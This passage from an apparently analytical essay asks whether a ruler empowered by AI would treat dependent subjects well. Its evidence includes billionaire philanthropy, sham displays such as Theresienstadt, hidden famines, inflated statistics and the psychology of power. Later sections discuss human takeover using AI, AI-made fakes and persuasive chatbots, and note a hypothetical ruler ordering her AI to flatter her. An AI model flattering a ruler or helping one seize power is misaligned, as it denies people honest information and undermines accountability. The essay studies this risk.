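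Equatorial Guinea has far less oil money per head than the UAE, but enough to do much better than it does. United Nations estimates put its death rate for children under five at around 70 per thousand births, almost twice the world average. The rate is about 20 in Vietnam, which is poorer per head, and between about 5 and 10 in the Gulf monarchies.

President Obiang has cared what people think of him. In 2008 he offered UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, $3 million for a life sciences prize in his name. After protests, UNESCO removed his name but kept the prize. For an African Union summit in 2011, he built a resort with 52 villas for visiting heads of state. Human Rights Watch found that in 2008 and 2011 his government spent 2 to 3 per cent of its budget on health and education, and about 80 per cent on large construction projects. He seems to have wanted esteem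 mainly from other presidents and international bodies, who did not depend on his country's clinics.

In both the Gulf and the Roman cities, members of the ruler's own community received the most, and the people who did the hardest work received the least. A dependent population would therefore do better if its ruler thought of it as her own people. Usefulness alone would not be enough to protect it, though it might survive without being useful.

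### What the very rich give away today

Very rich people in democracies do not rule anyone, but they can ignore most requests for their money, and many want to be thought generous. Alexander is optimistic partly because of what such people say they will give, but their giving so far is less impressive.

Forbes calculated in 2023 that the 400 richest Americans had given away more than $250 billion over their lifetimes, less than 6 per cent of their combined wealth. Forbes counted only money that had reached charities. Including what donors had put into their own foundations but not yet spent would have raised the total, but that money had not yet helped anyone in need.

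As in the dictator games, a few very generous people raise the average. MacKenzie Scott, who received a large holding of Amazon shares when she divorced the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, gave away more than $26 billion between 2019 and the end of 2025, and still had more than that left. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away almost everything and lived in a rented flat.

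In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett set up the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. More than 250 people, couples and families have signed it, though it has no legal force. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing research group, found in 2025 that among the original American signatories, only John and Laura Arnold had given away enough while alive to keep the promise. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, eight had given away half or more.

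Many of the others may intend to do it later, but their fortunes are growing faster than they are giving them away. The institute found that the 32 original signatories who were still billionaires had become 283 per cent richer since 2010, before allowing for inflation. That is about 9 per cent a year after their giving, so they would have had to give away nearly another 9 per cent of their wealth every year just to stop getting richer. A ruler who expected to live for centuries could put off leaving her fortune to others indefinitely.

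Much of what the rich give goes to people who are not poor. The institute estimates that roughly 80 per cent of the original signatories' donations went to private foundations, which can hold the money for decades. Universities, hospitals and museums are also popular, and they often put the donor's name on a building, as Greek cities did.

Forbes's 6 per cent is the share of their wealth that billionaires give away over a lifetime, whereas Alexander's 1 per cent is a share of output every year. Spread over thirty years, the billionaires' giving comes to about 0.2 per cent of today's fortunes a year, and only part of that reaches the poor. People as generous as today's billionaires might therefore leave others worse off after hundredfold growth, but could support them very comfortably after the millionfold growth Alexander also considers.

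Founders of AI companies have promised more than most. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the Giving Pledge with his husband in 2024, and said they would focus on technology that helps create abundance. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, signed it in 2012. According to *The New York Times*, his foundation gave away less than American tax law required in each year from 2021 to 2023, and fell $421 million short in 2023.

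We can't yet tell much from these promises about how much of the pledged wealth will reach people in need. Anthropic was still a private company when Amodei wrote, so most of the founders' wealth was in shares they could not easily sell. Altman's chosen cause could be very good for the poor, or it could mean investing in more technology.

Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, made their promise earlier, so there is more of a record. In 2015 they said they would give 99 per cent of their Facebook shares to good causes during their lives. Chan had also helped found a free school in East Palo Alto, California, which offered poor families health care as well as teaching. In 2025 the school announced it would close the following summer, after the couple's organisation, by then concentrating on biology and AI, decided to stop funding it. The organisation promised $50 million to help the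 families and the area. Its medical research may eventually save far more people than the school could have taught, but the parents had no say in the decision.

OpenAI tried to make its promise harder to drop by limiting, from 2019, how much investors could earn and assigning anything above the limit to the charity that controlled the company. When it reorganised in October 2025, it removed the limits. The charity kept formal control and received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, with a right to more if the company's value rose more than tenfold. This made it one of the richest charities in the world. But the original arrangement would have given it nearly everything if AI became as valuable as OpenAI hoped, and the company renegotiated it once that began to look possible. OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who won some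 concessions on safety and oversight, but a ruler would not need such approval.

Amodei appeals to self-interest as well as generosity. In the same essay, he argues for higher taxes on the rich and warns other billionaires that if they do not support a sensible version, an angry public will impose a worse one. This is good advice where the public can vote for such a tax.

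## How rulers win esteem with appearances

A $3 million UNESCO prize would have been a cheap way for President Obiang to improve his reputation, but UNESCO did not let him keep his name on it. Other rulers have had more success by tidying places up before visitors came, hiding famines, publishing false figures, signing promises they did not keep and controlling what their people heard. Leopold II's image as a philanthropist rested on similar methods. In the earlier model of provision and display, a ruler benefits from such methods when the audience seldom sees real conditions and the ruler loses little by being caught.

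### The Red Cross at Theresienstadt

Historians think the story of the most famous sham settlements is greatly exaggerated. According to the story, the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin put up portable villages along the Dnieper when Catherine the Great travelled to Crimea in 1787, then moved them downriver so that she would see them again.

Theresienstadt is much better documented. The SS set up this ghetto and transit camp for Jews in a Czech fortress town in 1941. About 155,000 people passed through it. Some 35,000 died there of hunger and disease, and 83,000 more died after the SS deported them.

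The International Committee of the Red Cross began asking to visit Theresienstadt in September 1942. *What did he really see?* (Palmieri, 2026) describes 22 months of negotiation, during which the Germans postponed the visit five times. From February 1944 the SS cleaned and renamed the streets and set up sham shops and a school. In May it sent 7,503 people to Auschwitz, choosing many who were old, sick or disabled. *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (Holocaust.cz) reports that officials checked the visitors' route several times beforehand and told disabled prisoners to stay off the street.

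On 23 June the ICRC's delegate, Maurice Rossel, spent eight hours in Theresienstadt with two Danish officials. The SS had ordered Paul Eppstein, the head of the Jewish council, to pose as mayor and read out a speech it had written. Eppstein had a black eye from a beating by the commandant. Rossel reported that conditions were acceptable and that nobody was deported from there.

Palmieri, a historian writing for the ICRC, doubts that the show fooled Rossel. In his report, Rossel repeatedly expresses astonishment, for instance at food that people could not get in Prague, and he told his hosts he was surprised that they had postponed the visit so often when everything was in such good order. Palmieri takes this as sarcasm. That is a generous reading, because Rossel refused to retract the report when the film director Claude Lanzmann interviewed him in 1979. Even if Palmieri is right, a reader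 in 1944 who missed the sarcasm would have concluded that the prisoners were well fed.

The ICRC, Rossel's employer, also had reasons not to press too hard. Palmieri thinks it expected the Germans to stage the visit, and chose a delegate with only a few months' experience partly so that it could blame him if things went badly. It also feared that it would lose access to other camps if it refused. Inspectors who need a ruler's permission for their next visit will find it hard to call the current one a fraud.

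The clean-up helped the remaining prisoners a little. One survivor remembered that summer as the best time they had there. In September and October the SS deported another 18,400 people to Auschwitz, including most of those who had appeared in a propaganda film shot in the improved streets. The Germans never showed the film, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

The SS had also been keeping families from Theresienstadt in a separate camp at Auschwitz, with a few privileges, to mislead the outside world. Less than three weeks after Rossel's visit, it closed that camp and murdered most of the people still in it. It probably no longer expected anyone to ask to see them.

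### Hidden famines

A ruler who can keep visitors from seeing hardship does not need to disguise it. In 1973 people were starving in Wollo, a province in northern Ethiopia, but the government of Emperor Haile Selassie kept quiet about the famine. Haile Selassie was one of Africa's most respected statesmen, and that May he hosted other heads of state for the tenth anniversary of the Organisation of African Unity. When UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, drafted a report on the famine to attract foreign aid, a minister reportedly answered that Ethiopia would rather go without the aid than suffer the embarrassment.

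In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen found that Ethiopia's harvest in 1973 was only a little below normal. People in Wollo had lost their crops and animals and could not afford food, and traders were taking grain out of the province. Relief would therefore have been quite easy to organise, but it came only after British television showed Jonathan Dimbleby's film *The Unknown Famine* in October 1973. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 40,000 to 200,000.

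In September 1974, the night before army officers deposed Haile Selassie, they had a film about the famine broadcast in Ethiopia with pictures of imperial luxury cut into it. Hiding the famine probably hurt his reputation more than admitting it would have, but the exposure ruined him because his army could turn on him.

China's leaders hid a far worse famine, which killed between 15 and 45 million people around 1960. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise the country in a few years, local officials competed to report record harvests, and the state took grain from the villages based on those reports. The state exported about 4.2 million tonnes of grain in 1959, more than ever before, and about 2.7 million in 1960. The 1959 exports alone would have given 23 million people half a kilo of grain a day for a year.

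The government wanted the money for machinery and for repaying Soviet loans, but it also wanted to look successful. It gave grain to friendly countries while its own people starved, and it rejected suggestions of foreign relief. At first Mao may have believed the harvest reports. But when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him, and other officials saw that criticism was dangerous. In Xinyang, a prefecture where about a million people died, officials blocked the roads and held back letters to keep the news from getting out. China began importing grain in bulk only in 1961.

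In both countries, the rulers' desire for a good reputation actively caused harm. A ruler who didn't care what foreigners thought would have had no reason to turn down free food.

### False figures

The 1937 Soviet census counted millions fewer people than Stalin had led everyone to expect, largely because of the famine of 1932–33. He suppressed the results and had the officials in charge shot.

Most false statistics are less dramatic, and economists have found a way to estimate how false they are. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official growth figures for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with satellite measurements of light at night. Places get brighter as their economies grow, and a government can hardly fake the light. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies.

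He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper gives the example of a country that grows by 2 per cent a year and reports 2.7. If it did that for all 21 years, its economy would grow by 52 per cent, but its official figures would show 75 per cent.

Light might track output differently in autocracies for reasons other than exaggeration, such as different industries. Martinez accounted for many such differences, and the gap remained. It was also wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as before elections and in years of low growth. In a 2022 interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, he said that autocracies avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as foreign trade. The excess growth is in public investment and government consumption. Using the same kind of satellite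 data, Ho Fai Chan found that democracies also overstate growth, and that support for the government tends to rise afterwards.

Even governments that lie seem to prefer lies they are unlikely to be caught in. That is mildly encouraging for a dependent population if outsiders can check the figures that matter to it, such as how many of its children die. An accurate growth figure would help it little, because growth can be high while the poorest people have nothing.

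### Treaties that change nothing

A ruler can also get credit for promises. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied the six main United Nations human rights treaties and how governments behaved from 1976 to 1999, scoring each country every year on a five-point scale covering political killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, but abuses there were extreme in 1994 and 1995.

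Guatemala was not unusual. Countries that ratified more treaties did not treat people better. In the main results they treated people somewhat worse, but this difference shrinks and could easily be due to chance once the analysis allows for changes that affected all countries in a given year. The analysis also adjusts for wealth, population, democracy and past repression, so the finding does not just reflect poor dictatorships signing more treaties.

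Governments risk little by ratifying these treaties because the committees that monitor them have no power to enforce them. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suspect that ratifying can even shield a government, since critics find it harder to pressure a state that has already accepted every obligation. But campaigners can quote the treaties back at the government, as Scott's serf could quote his lord's idea of a good lord. Countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had better human rights records, though part of the reason may be that repressive governments make it hard to join organisations.

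Later research is more hopeful about some countries. According to *Justice Lost*, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that treaties matter most where people have had governments that answered to them and refuse to go back to ones that don't. People who cannot vote or strike might remember an accountable government, but they would have few ways to refuse.

### Dictators who want to look competent

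Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, describe a kind of ruler they later called a "spin dictator". He wants people to think he is good at his job, whereas Stalin wanted them to fear him and believe in an ideology. A spin dictator holds elections, talks about public services and hides whatever violence he uses, because visible violence would spoil the impression. Lee Kuan Yew, who ruled Singapore for three decades, recalled that when students occupied their schools, he cut off the water and electricity and told their parents that dysentery was about to spread. After the massacre near Tiananmen Square in 1989, he told China's premier that it had been foolish to stage such a thing in front of the world's television cameras.

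Guriev and Treisman collected estimates of repression under rulers of non-democracies who came to power after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Among those who started in the 1980s, 62 per cent had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 per cent of those who started in the 2000s. The share who at some point held more than 1,000 political prisoners fell from 59 per cent for those who started in the 1970s to 16 per cent for the 2000s group. Better monitoring should have pushed the later numbers up, so the real decline may be larger.

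Many people are presumably alive because their ruler wanted to look like a capable administrator, but such a ruler may still be incompetent. Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* presents a formal model in which an incompetent ruler's reputation can keep growing while living standards fall, provided no economic shock is too large. Well-educated people are harder to fool. In autocracies they tend to be more critical of the government than other people are, so the ruler buys them off or censors them, and aims his propaganda at everybody else.

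Their explanation for the change is less comforting for a dependent population. They emphasise the spread of higher education, which comes with a modern economy and makes crude repression harder. Rulers also have reason to consider what will happen to them after they leave office. Of those with no recorded political killings, 36 per cent went into exile, went to prison or died within a year of leaving office, compared with 86 per cent of those with more than 10,000 killings a year. A ruler who did not need educated workers and never expected to leave office would have neither of these reasons to be gentle.

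### The killing of disabled people in Germany

From 1939 the Nazi government murdered disabled people living in institutions, whom it considered a genetic danger and a waste of money. Few modern governments have discussed so openly among their own officials what to do with people they thought useless.

According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program*, doctors and nurses first killed children, by starving them or giving them overdoses. For adults, an office at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, known as T4, sent institutions a questionnaire that looked like a statistical survey but emphasized whether each patient could work. Teams of three doctors chose victims from the completed forms. From January 1940, T4's staff gassed them at six sites, burned the bodies, and sent each family an urn of ashes with an invented cause of death. By their own count, they had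 killed 70,273 people by August 1941.

The killings did not stay secret. People in Vienna protested in 1940, and the Nazi Party's newspaper had to deny rumours about gas chambers, as *Response to 'Non-complicit'* recounts. In July 1940 Paul Gerhard Braune, a pastor who ran an institution near Berlin, sent Hitler a private memorandum on what he had found out. He spent three months in custody for it, according to T4-Denkmal's *Church representatives*, and the killing went on for another year.

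On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, described the murders from the pulpit (German History in Documents and Images, *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon*). He named the hospitals, quoted the law on murder and said he had reported the crime to the police and the public prosecutor, without result. He also warned his listeners that once the state could kill "unproductive" people, it could kill any of them when they grew old. People passed thousands of copies of the sermon around the country.

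One propaganda official wanted to hang Bishop Galen. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, thought this would lose the regime the support of Münster, and perhaps all of Westphalia, for the rest of the war. A separate memorandum recorded a concern that families with someone at the front might believe the state would kill badly wounded soldiers too. Goebbels preferred to deal with the churches after the war, remarking that revenge was best enjoyed cold. The regime left Galen alone but persecuted lower-ranking priests who had read out his sermon, according to the museum's *German Bishop Condemns the Killing of People with Disabilities*.

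Hitler ordered a halt to T4 on about 24 August. Historians usually credit the protests, but The Conversation (2023) suggests that he stopped the program because it had reached its quota of 70,000. The final count is very close to that figure. But the order also came three weeks after the sermon, when Hitler's officials were clearly alarmed. Having met the target may have made it easy for him to give way.

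He conceded little. The order exempted the killing of children, as *Euthanasia tactics* points out. At the Spiegelgrund clinic in Vienna, 30 patients had died by late June 1941 and 71 by late October. From 1942 doctors and nurses across Germany resumed killing adults, using drugs and starvation instead of gas. They did this in ordinary hospitals, at a pace set by local authorities, and patients were no longer bused to a few notorious sites. The museum puts the total at 250,000 deaths, while Pearce, in *Remembering the 'Unwanted' Victims*, gives about 200,000 in Germany and Austria and at least 100,000 elsewhere. On either estimate, the 70,273 were a minority of the deaths.

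Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, thought the mistake was in how T4 was carried out. He said his own men would have done it without "useless uproar among the people", according to an extract from Robert Jay Lifton's *The Nazi Doctors* on the website PHDN. Many of T4's staff went on to run death camps in occupied Poland.

The German government cared what Catholics, soldiers and soldiers' families thought because it could not fight the war without them. Nobody in the government cared what the patients thought. Any benefit to the patients came from having relatives among the people it needed. Galen called the patients "members of our families". He did not extend his protest to everyone the regime was murdering, and six weeks after the sermon he wrote a letter endorsing Hitler's war against "Judeo-Bolshevism". A ruler with automated forces would not depend on soldiers or their families, and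 could ignore a bishop's congregation as easily as the patients.

### What makes appearances fail

These deceptions worked best when observers saw only what the ruler chose to show them. Rossel could not speak to any prisoner in private. Palmieri notes that the ICRC normally insisted on private interviews when it visited prisoners of war, because the camps always knew about visits in advance and could prepare.

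Europe's Committee for the Prevention of Torture has stronger powers. It can enter any place of detention in a member state at very short notice and talk privately with anyone there. But it has those powers only because governments agreed to them, and governments can withdraw, as Russia did in 2025 from the convention that set up the committee.

Free reporting can help where there are no official inspectors. Sen has argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India had famines under British rule but no major one after independence in 1947, even when harvests failed, while China had the largest famine in history. Sen's explanation is that a government learns from newspapers where people are going hungry, and elections make it dangerous for the government to do nothing.

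A ruler who faces no elections would feel only the first of these. The Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about three million people, comes fairly close to a test, since Bengalis could not vote out the government in London. For months officials played the famine down. In August Ian Stephens, the editor of *The Statesman* in Calcutta, published photographs of the dying, and in October he followed them with fierce editorials. Members of Parliament began asking questions, and large-scale relief started that autumn. Sen gives the newspaper much of the credit. Some should probably go to Archibald Wavell, who became viceroy in October and brought in the army. Britain also had a strong interest in keeping order in a province next to the Japanese front.

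Reporters are better at exposing sudden disasters than ordinary deprivation, so a ruler who kept her subjects slightly hungry for decades might never face a scandal. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, as many extra people died in India about every eight years as had died in China's entire famine.

People who leave a country can reveal conditions that its ruler hides. In the late 1990s, researchers estimated how many people were dying in North Korea's famine by interviewing those who had crossed into China. Steady departures also embarrass a ruler, whatever the official figures show, which is one reason East Germany built a wall. A ruler who had no use for her subjects' labour might still stop them from leaving because of what they would say. If she ruled the whole world, they would have nowhere else to go.

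### Cheaper fakes and cheaper checks

The SS spent months improving real streets, and even that sham left some prisoners better off for a summer. With AI, a ruler could produce footage of full wards and smiling patients without improving a real hospital. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, prompted OpenAI's video generator Sora for clips supporting 20 false claims and got convincing ones for 16. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a test collection published in 2025, contains fakes that people had shared online, and freely available detection software did far worse on them than on older collections.

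Labels have not solved the problem either. Companies can attach a hidden record of how a video was made. When *The Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI video to eight platforms in October 2025, only one told viewers anything about its origin, and they had to open the description to find it.

AI can also do the work of a spin dictator's television stations. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk about politics with chatbots. The chatbots changed people's minds, mostly by making many factual claims. The techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

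Checking has also become easier, at least from a distance. In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, captured the besieged city of El Fasher, where communications were largely down. Within days the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University published satellite images showing what looked like bodies and bloodstained ground. Two months later the lab reported that the group was burying and burning remains. AI should let small teams search such images of a whole country every week. Satellite images can show a mass grave, an unlit town or a failed crop, but not whether a clinic has any medicine.

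Monitors need money and access, and governments control much of both. The United States set up its Famine Early Warning Systems Network after the Ethiopian famine of the 1980s. The network went offline for several months in 2025 when the Trump administration froze foreign aid. That March, the administration also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the United States had been paying for. In January 2026, Iran shut down the internet while its forces crushed nationwide protests. Officials later gave a death toll of about 3,100, while HRANA, a monitoring group based in the United States, counted about twice as many, and outsiders could not use satellite images to determine which count was right.

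In the model of provision and display, the cost of making a fake hardly matters as long as exposure humiliates the ruler. The greater danger is that exposure stops being humiliating. If everyone knows any footage might be false, a ruler caught on camera can deny that it is real, and people tired of arguing about videos may not care.

When people distrust films of hospitals, the films become less useful to any ruler, so an honest ruler has more reason to let inspectors in. If inspectors could arrive without warning and talk to the patients alone, a ruler with sham hospitals would have to find doctors before allowing the same inspections.

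## How the motive varies between rulers and over time

Rulers differ greatly in how much they want admiration and what they will do to get it, and a dependent population cannot choose one who will, for example, let inspectors into its hospitals. A ruler may also change her mind, or die and be replaced.

### What sort of person takes power

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson thinks that someone who used AI to take over the world would probably be morally worse than average. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and those willing to seize power are more likely to have "dark triad" traits: narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and a lack of remorse) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people).

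Davidson argues that whether somebody seizes power depends more on their respect for the law and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. An idealist who was sure she could run the world better than anyone else might therefore take it over, just as a cruel person might. She might treat her subjects well, but someone who broke the rules to gain power might also break her promises to them.

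Research on ordinary leaders suggests that selection for narcissism and psychopathy is fairly mild. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Emily Grijalva and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.16 between narcissism and becoming a leader, largely because narcissists tend to be outgoing. In 2019, Karen Landay and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.07 for psychopathy. Even weak correlations matter when selection is extreme. If these correlations held all the way to the top, the most powerful person in a million would typically be above average in both traits but far from extreme, more narcissistic than about 79 per cent of people and more psychopathic than about 64 per cent.

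Autocrats may have worse personalities than other politicians. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros compared experts' ratings of 14 autocratic leaders and 143 other politicians. The experts rated the autocrats as less agreeable and higher in dark traits. But they knew how the autocrats governed and may have inferred their personalities from their policies.

A narcissistic ruler's unusually strong desire for admiration may not give her subjects more leverage, because she would probably care less about how they lived and might react badly if they did not admire her. In an experiment published in 1998, Brad Bushman and Roy Baumeister praised or insulted students' essays, then let the students blast the supposed critic with noise. Narcissists who had received insults were the most aggressive.

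Some narcissists pride themselves on their kindness. Jochen Gebauer and colleagues call them communal narcissists and identify them by whether they agree with statements such as "I am the most helpful person I know". Later research found that they are not noticeably more helpful when someone else measures their helpfulness. A ruler like this might sincerely believe that she was her people's greatest benefactor while giving them very little, and she would not need to act generously to satisfy her own conscience.

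### What power does to people

Power might also change a previously decent person. The best-known evidence comes from *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006). Some participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their own forehead. A third of those who had recalled having power drew it so that it looked correct from their own point of view but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

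In another of these experiments, 42 students read about a colleague who has a bad dinner at a restaurant and then emails the friend who recommended it to say it was "marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend did not. Students who had recalled being powerful were more likely to assume that the friend would recognize the sarcasm, as if the friend also knew the dinner was bad. On average, they rated how sincere the message would seem to the friend at 3.74, compared with 4.84 for the other students.

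Neither result has held up well. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people. The two groups averaged 3.75 and 3.80, a difference that could easily be chance. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried the forehead test in person and online. Only their American online sample leaned in the predicted direction, and the combined result was consistent with no effect.

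The claim that rich people behave worse has also been hard to replicate. In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. *Social status and unethical behavior* (2023) repeated their field studies with larger samples and found no sign of the effect.

Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined 48 Chinese and English papers, with 14,871 participants, on whether feeling powerful makes people more or less helpful. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more helpfully people behaved after an experimenter had made them feel powerful rather than powerless.

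| Circumstances | Number of results | Difference | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 106 | −0.08 | −0.26 to 0.11 |
| Other people could see the behaviour | 10 | +0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| Nobody could see it | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| The appeal stressed benefits to the helper | 11 | +0.72 | 0.33 to 1.12 |
| The appeal stressed benefits to others | 6 | −0.07 | −0.43 to 0.30 |

On average, feeling powerful made no clear difference to how helpful people were. It made them much more helpful when others could see them, and perhaps less helpful when nobody could. Only a few results deal with visibility, so more research could change these figures a good deal. If they are right, power makes people more concerned to look generous. That would help the subjects a ruler meets in public, but might harm those she never sees.

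Wanting a good name can also discourage good deeds. In experiments reported in *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), people in powerful roles were more willing than people in admired roles to help someone even if it hurt their own reputation. In a separate study of 150 people, those who felt powerful gave away more money anonymously, while those who felt admired gave less. A ruler who depends on admiration might therefore hesitate to help a group that her audience despises.

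*The destructive nature of power without status* (Fast, Halevy and Galinsky, 2012) studied people who had power but no respect. The researchers told 213 students that each would work with an unseen partner, either as an "Idea Producer", whom other students supposedly admired, or as a "Worker", whom they supposedly looked down on. Each student chose tasks that the partner would have to do to enter a draw for $50. Some of the tasks were demeaning, such as barking like a dog or saying "I am filthy" five times. Students with little power knew that the partner could retaliate by removing them from the draw, while those with more power faced no such risk.

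Powerful students in the despised role chose 1.12 demeaning tasks on average, compared with 0.67 for powerful students in the admired role. Among students with little power, status made no clear difference. Fast and colleagues suggest that flattery or respect might make people in despised but powerful jobs kinder. This is one modest experiment, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. But it points to a problem for a dependent population, whose good opinion may be all it can withhold. A ruler who felt despised might humiliate her subjects instead of trying to win them over.

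Few of these experiments last longer than an hour. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues followed people for somewhat longer in a game with real money, where leaders could take more for themselves by making their group worse off overall. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice did this more often. People who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but not as the game went on.

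Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, described a similar change in his autobiography. As a boy, he was sent by his owners to live in Baltimore with Sophia Auld, who had never controlled a slave before. She was kind to him and began teaching him to read. After her husband forbade the lessons, she became harsher than he was, and Douglass blamed "the fatal poison of irresponsible power". Her husband's orders and her neighbours' opinions may have changed her as much as her power over Douglass did.

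### Whether security would make a ruler kinder

People who worry about AI takeovers disagree about how complete security would change a ruler. Some think it would improve her, because power has seemed to corrupt people only because it has always come with danger. Most rulers fought rivals for power and then feared that losing it would mean death for themselves and their families. A ruler with loyal machines could stop being afraid. These optimists expect most people to behave better when they feel safe, and to become better people if they stay safe for decades.

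They add that greed and ignorance caused much of the suffering under past rulers. Leopold II wanted rubber, and Russian nobles seem to have squeezed their serfs hardest when they were close to ruin. Under Nikita Khrushchev, a Soviet party official in Ryazan promised to triple his region's meat deliveries in a year, and slaughtered dairy and breeding cattle to make it look as if he was succeeding. An honest AI adviser could have told Khrushchev that the plan was absurd. A ruler with abundant wealth and good advice would have no practical reason to hurt anyone, so even slightly more goodwill than malice would lead her to ask her machines to give everyone a good life.

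Optimists also argue that most people would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy. A ruler who wanted to be a hero might insist on festivals in her honour for a thousand years, but her subjects could tolerate that. She would also hear people call her a tyrant, and could ask her AI whether the criticism was fair. Optimists think that people grow by hearing criticism when they are safe, and that few grudges would last for centuries.

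Some defenders of a single ruler put the chance of a good long-term outcome at 90 per cent or more, though they admit this is largely a guess. They also accept that a truly sadistic ruler would be a catastrophe and that competition for power favours bad people. Many of them would prefer that nobody had such power. They defend a single ruler mainly because they think giving many people AI that could invent new weapons would be even more dangerous.

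The optimists' opponents answer that rulers have usually treated people worst when those people had least power over them. Leopold II was a tolerable king to the Belgians while his officials terrorised the Congo. The United States had little need for Native Americans' labour, and drove them off their land. Optimists reply that settlers wanted the land, whereas a ruler with galaxies would not need to take anybody's home. The opponents doubt that such abundance would be enough to protect people, because a ruler rich enough to provide for her favourite creatures might design new ones that she liked better than people.

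A benevolent ruler could also do great harm by forcing her idea of goodness on everyone. She might try to "cure" gay people, or to remake human nature as the Soviet Union hoped to. If she competed with others, the rulers who spent least on ordinary people might win.

Opponents also doubt that comfort improves anyone. They argue that people often change because something in their lives has gone wrong, and a ruler who could have any distraction she liked might never feel the need to change. One opponent imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces difficulties only when he requests them. The child would be unlikely to grow into the best version of himself, and an adult with unlimited power might not either.

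Some rulers have become milder over time and others harsher. Augustus took part in a purge while fighting for power, but ruled fairly mildly for four decades after defeating his last rival. The philosopher Seneca called this mildness exhausted cruelty. He was writing for the young emperor Nero, who began well and later had his own mother killed. Emperor Taizong of China governed carefully at first, but in 639 his minister Wei Zheng sent him a list of ten ways his conduct had worsened. Taizong had once avoided overworking his people, but according to Wei he now said that idleness made them unruly and hard labour made them easy to command. All three emperors still had enemies to fear, so their examples don't show how a completely secure ruler would behave.

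The optimists' case depends heavily on the ruler wanting honest advice. They argue that she would have to ask an AI to flatter her, and would remember asking. But rulers have often knowingly chosen flatterers, and optimists concede that a ruler might order her AI to flatter her too. In 2026 the United States government pressed Anthropic to drop limits on government use of the company's AI, which suggests that governments prefer obedient AI to AI that objects.

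Even an extremely rich ruler might not feel that she had enough. In the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader argues that luxuries keep turning into necessities, as air conditioning has. In a common model of this, each doubling of wealth brings the same extra satisfaction. Even in this model, a ruler who gave her subjects' satisfaction a hundredth of the weight she gave her own would share about 1 per cent of her wealth with them, however rich she became.

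The same readers disagree about whether a ruler would want people around at all. One thinks that most human desires, beyond the physical ones, are about other people, and that AI companions would not satisfy them. Another expects AI companions to be funnier, kinder and more interesting than humans, so a callous ruler might replace her human friends with them. Rulers would probably differ about this, as people already do about chatbots.

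A ruler who lived for centuries would have many chances to decide to treat everyone well, which optimists sometimes count as an advantage, but also many chances to take a permanent turn for the worse. Suppose that each year there is a chance g of the first and a chance b of the second, and that neither can be undone. The chance that she eventually settles on treating people well is then g/(g + b), which is two in three if g is 2 per cent and b is 1 per cent. Making both ten times smaller would delay the outcome without changing the odds.

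### Heirs and changes of heart

*Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, measured how much individual rulers affect economic growth. Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after any change of leader would be misleading. Jones and Olken therefore looked at 57 national leaders since the Second World War who had died in office from illness or an accident. Growth changed more after these deaths than chance would explain. The effect was strong in autocracies, particularly where no parties or legislature restrained the leader, but they found no clear effect in democracies.

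Jones and Olken's most famous example is China. By their figures, its economy grew by less than 2 per cent a year under Mao and more than 6 per cent a year after he died. William Easterly and Steven Pennings have since argued that growth figures are too erratic to show which particular autocrats were good for their economies. But Jones and Olken's broader finding fits the common-sense view that a leader's character matters more when nobody can overrule him. It would presumably matter most under a ruler whose officials and soldiers were machines, though growth is an imperfect guide to how such a ruler would treat her subjects.

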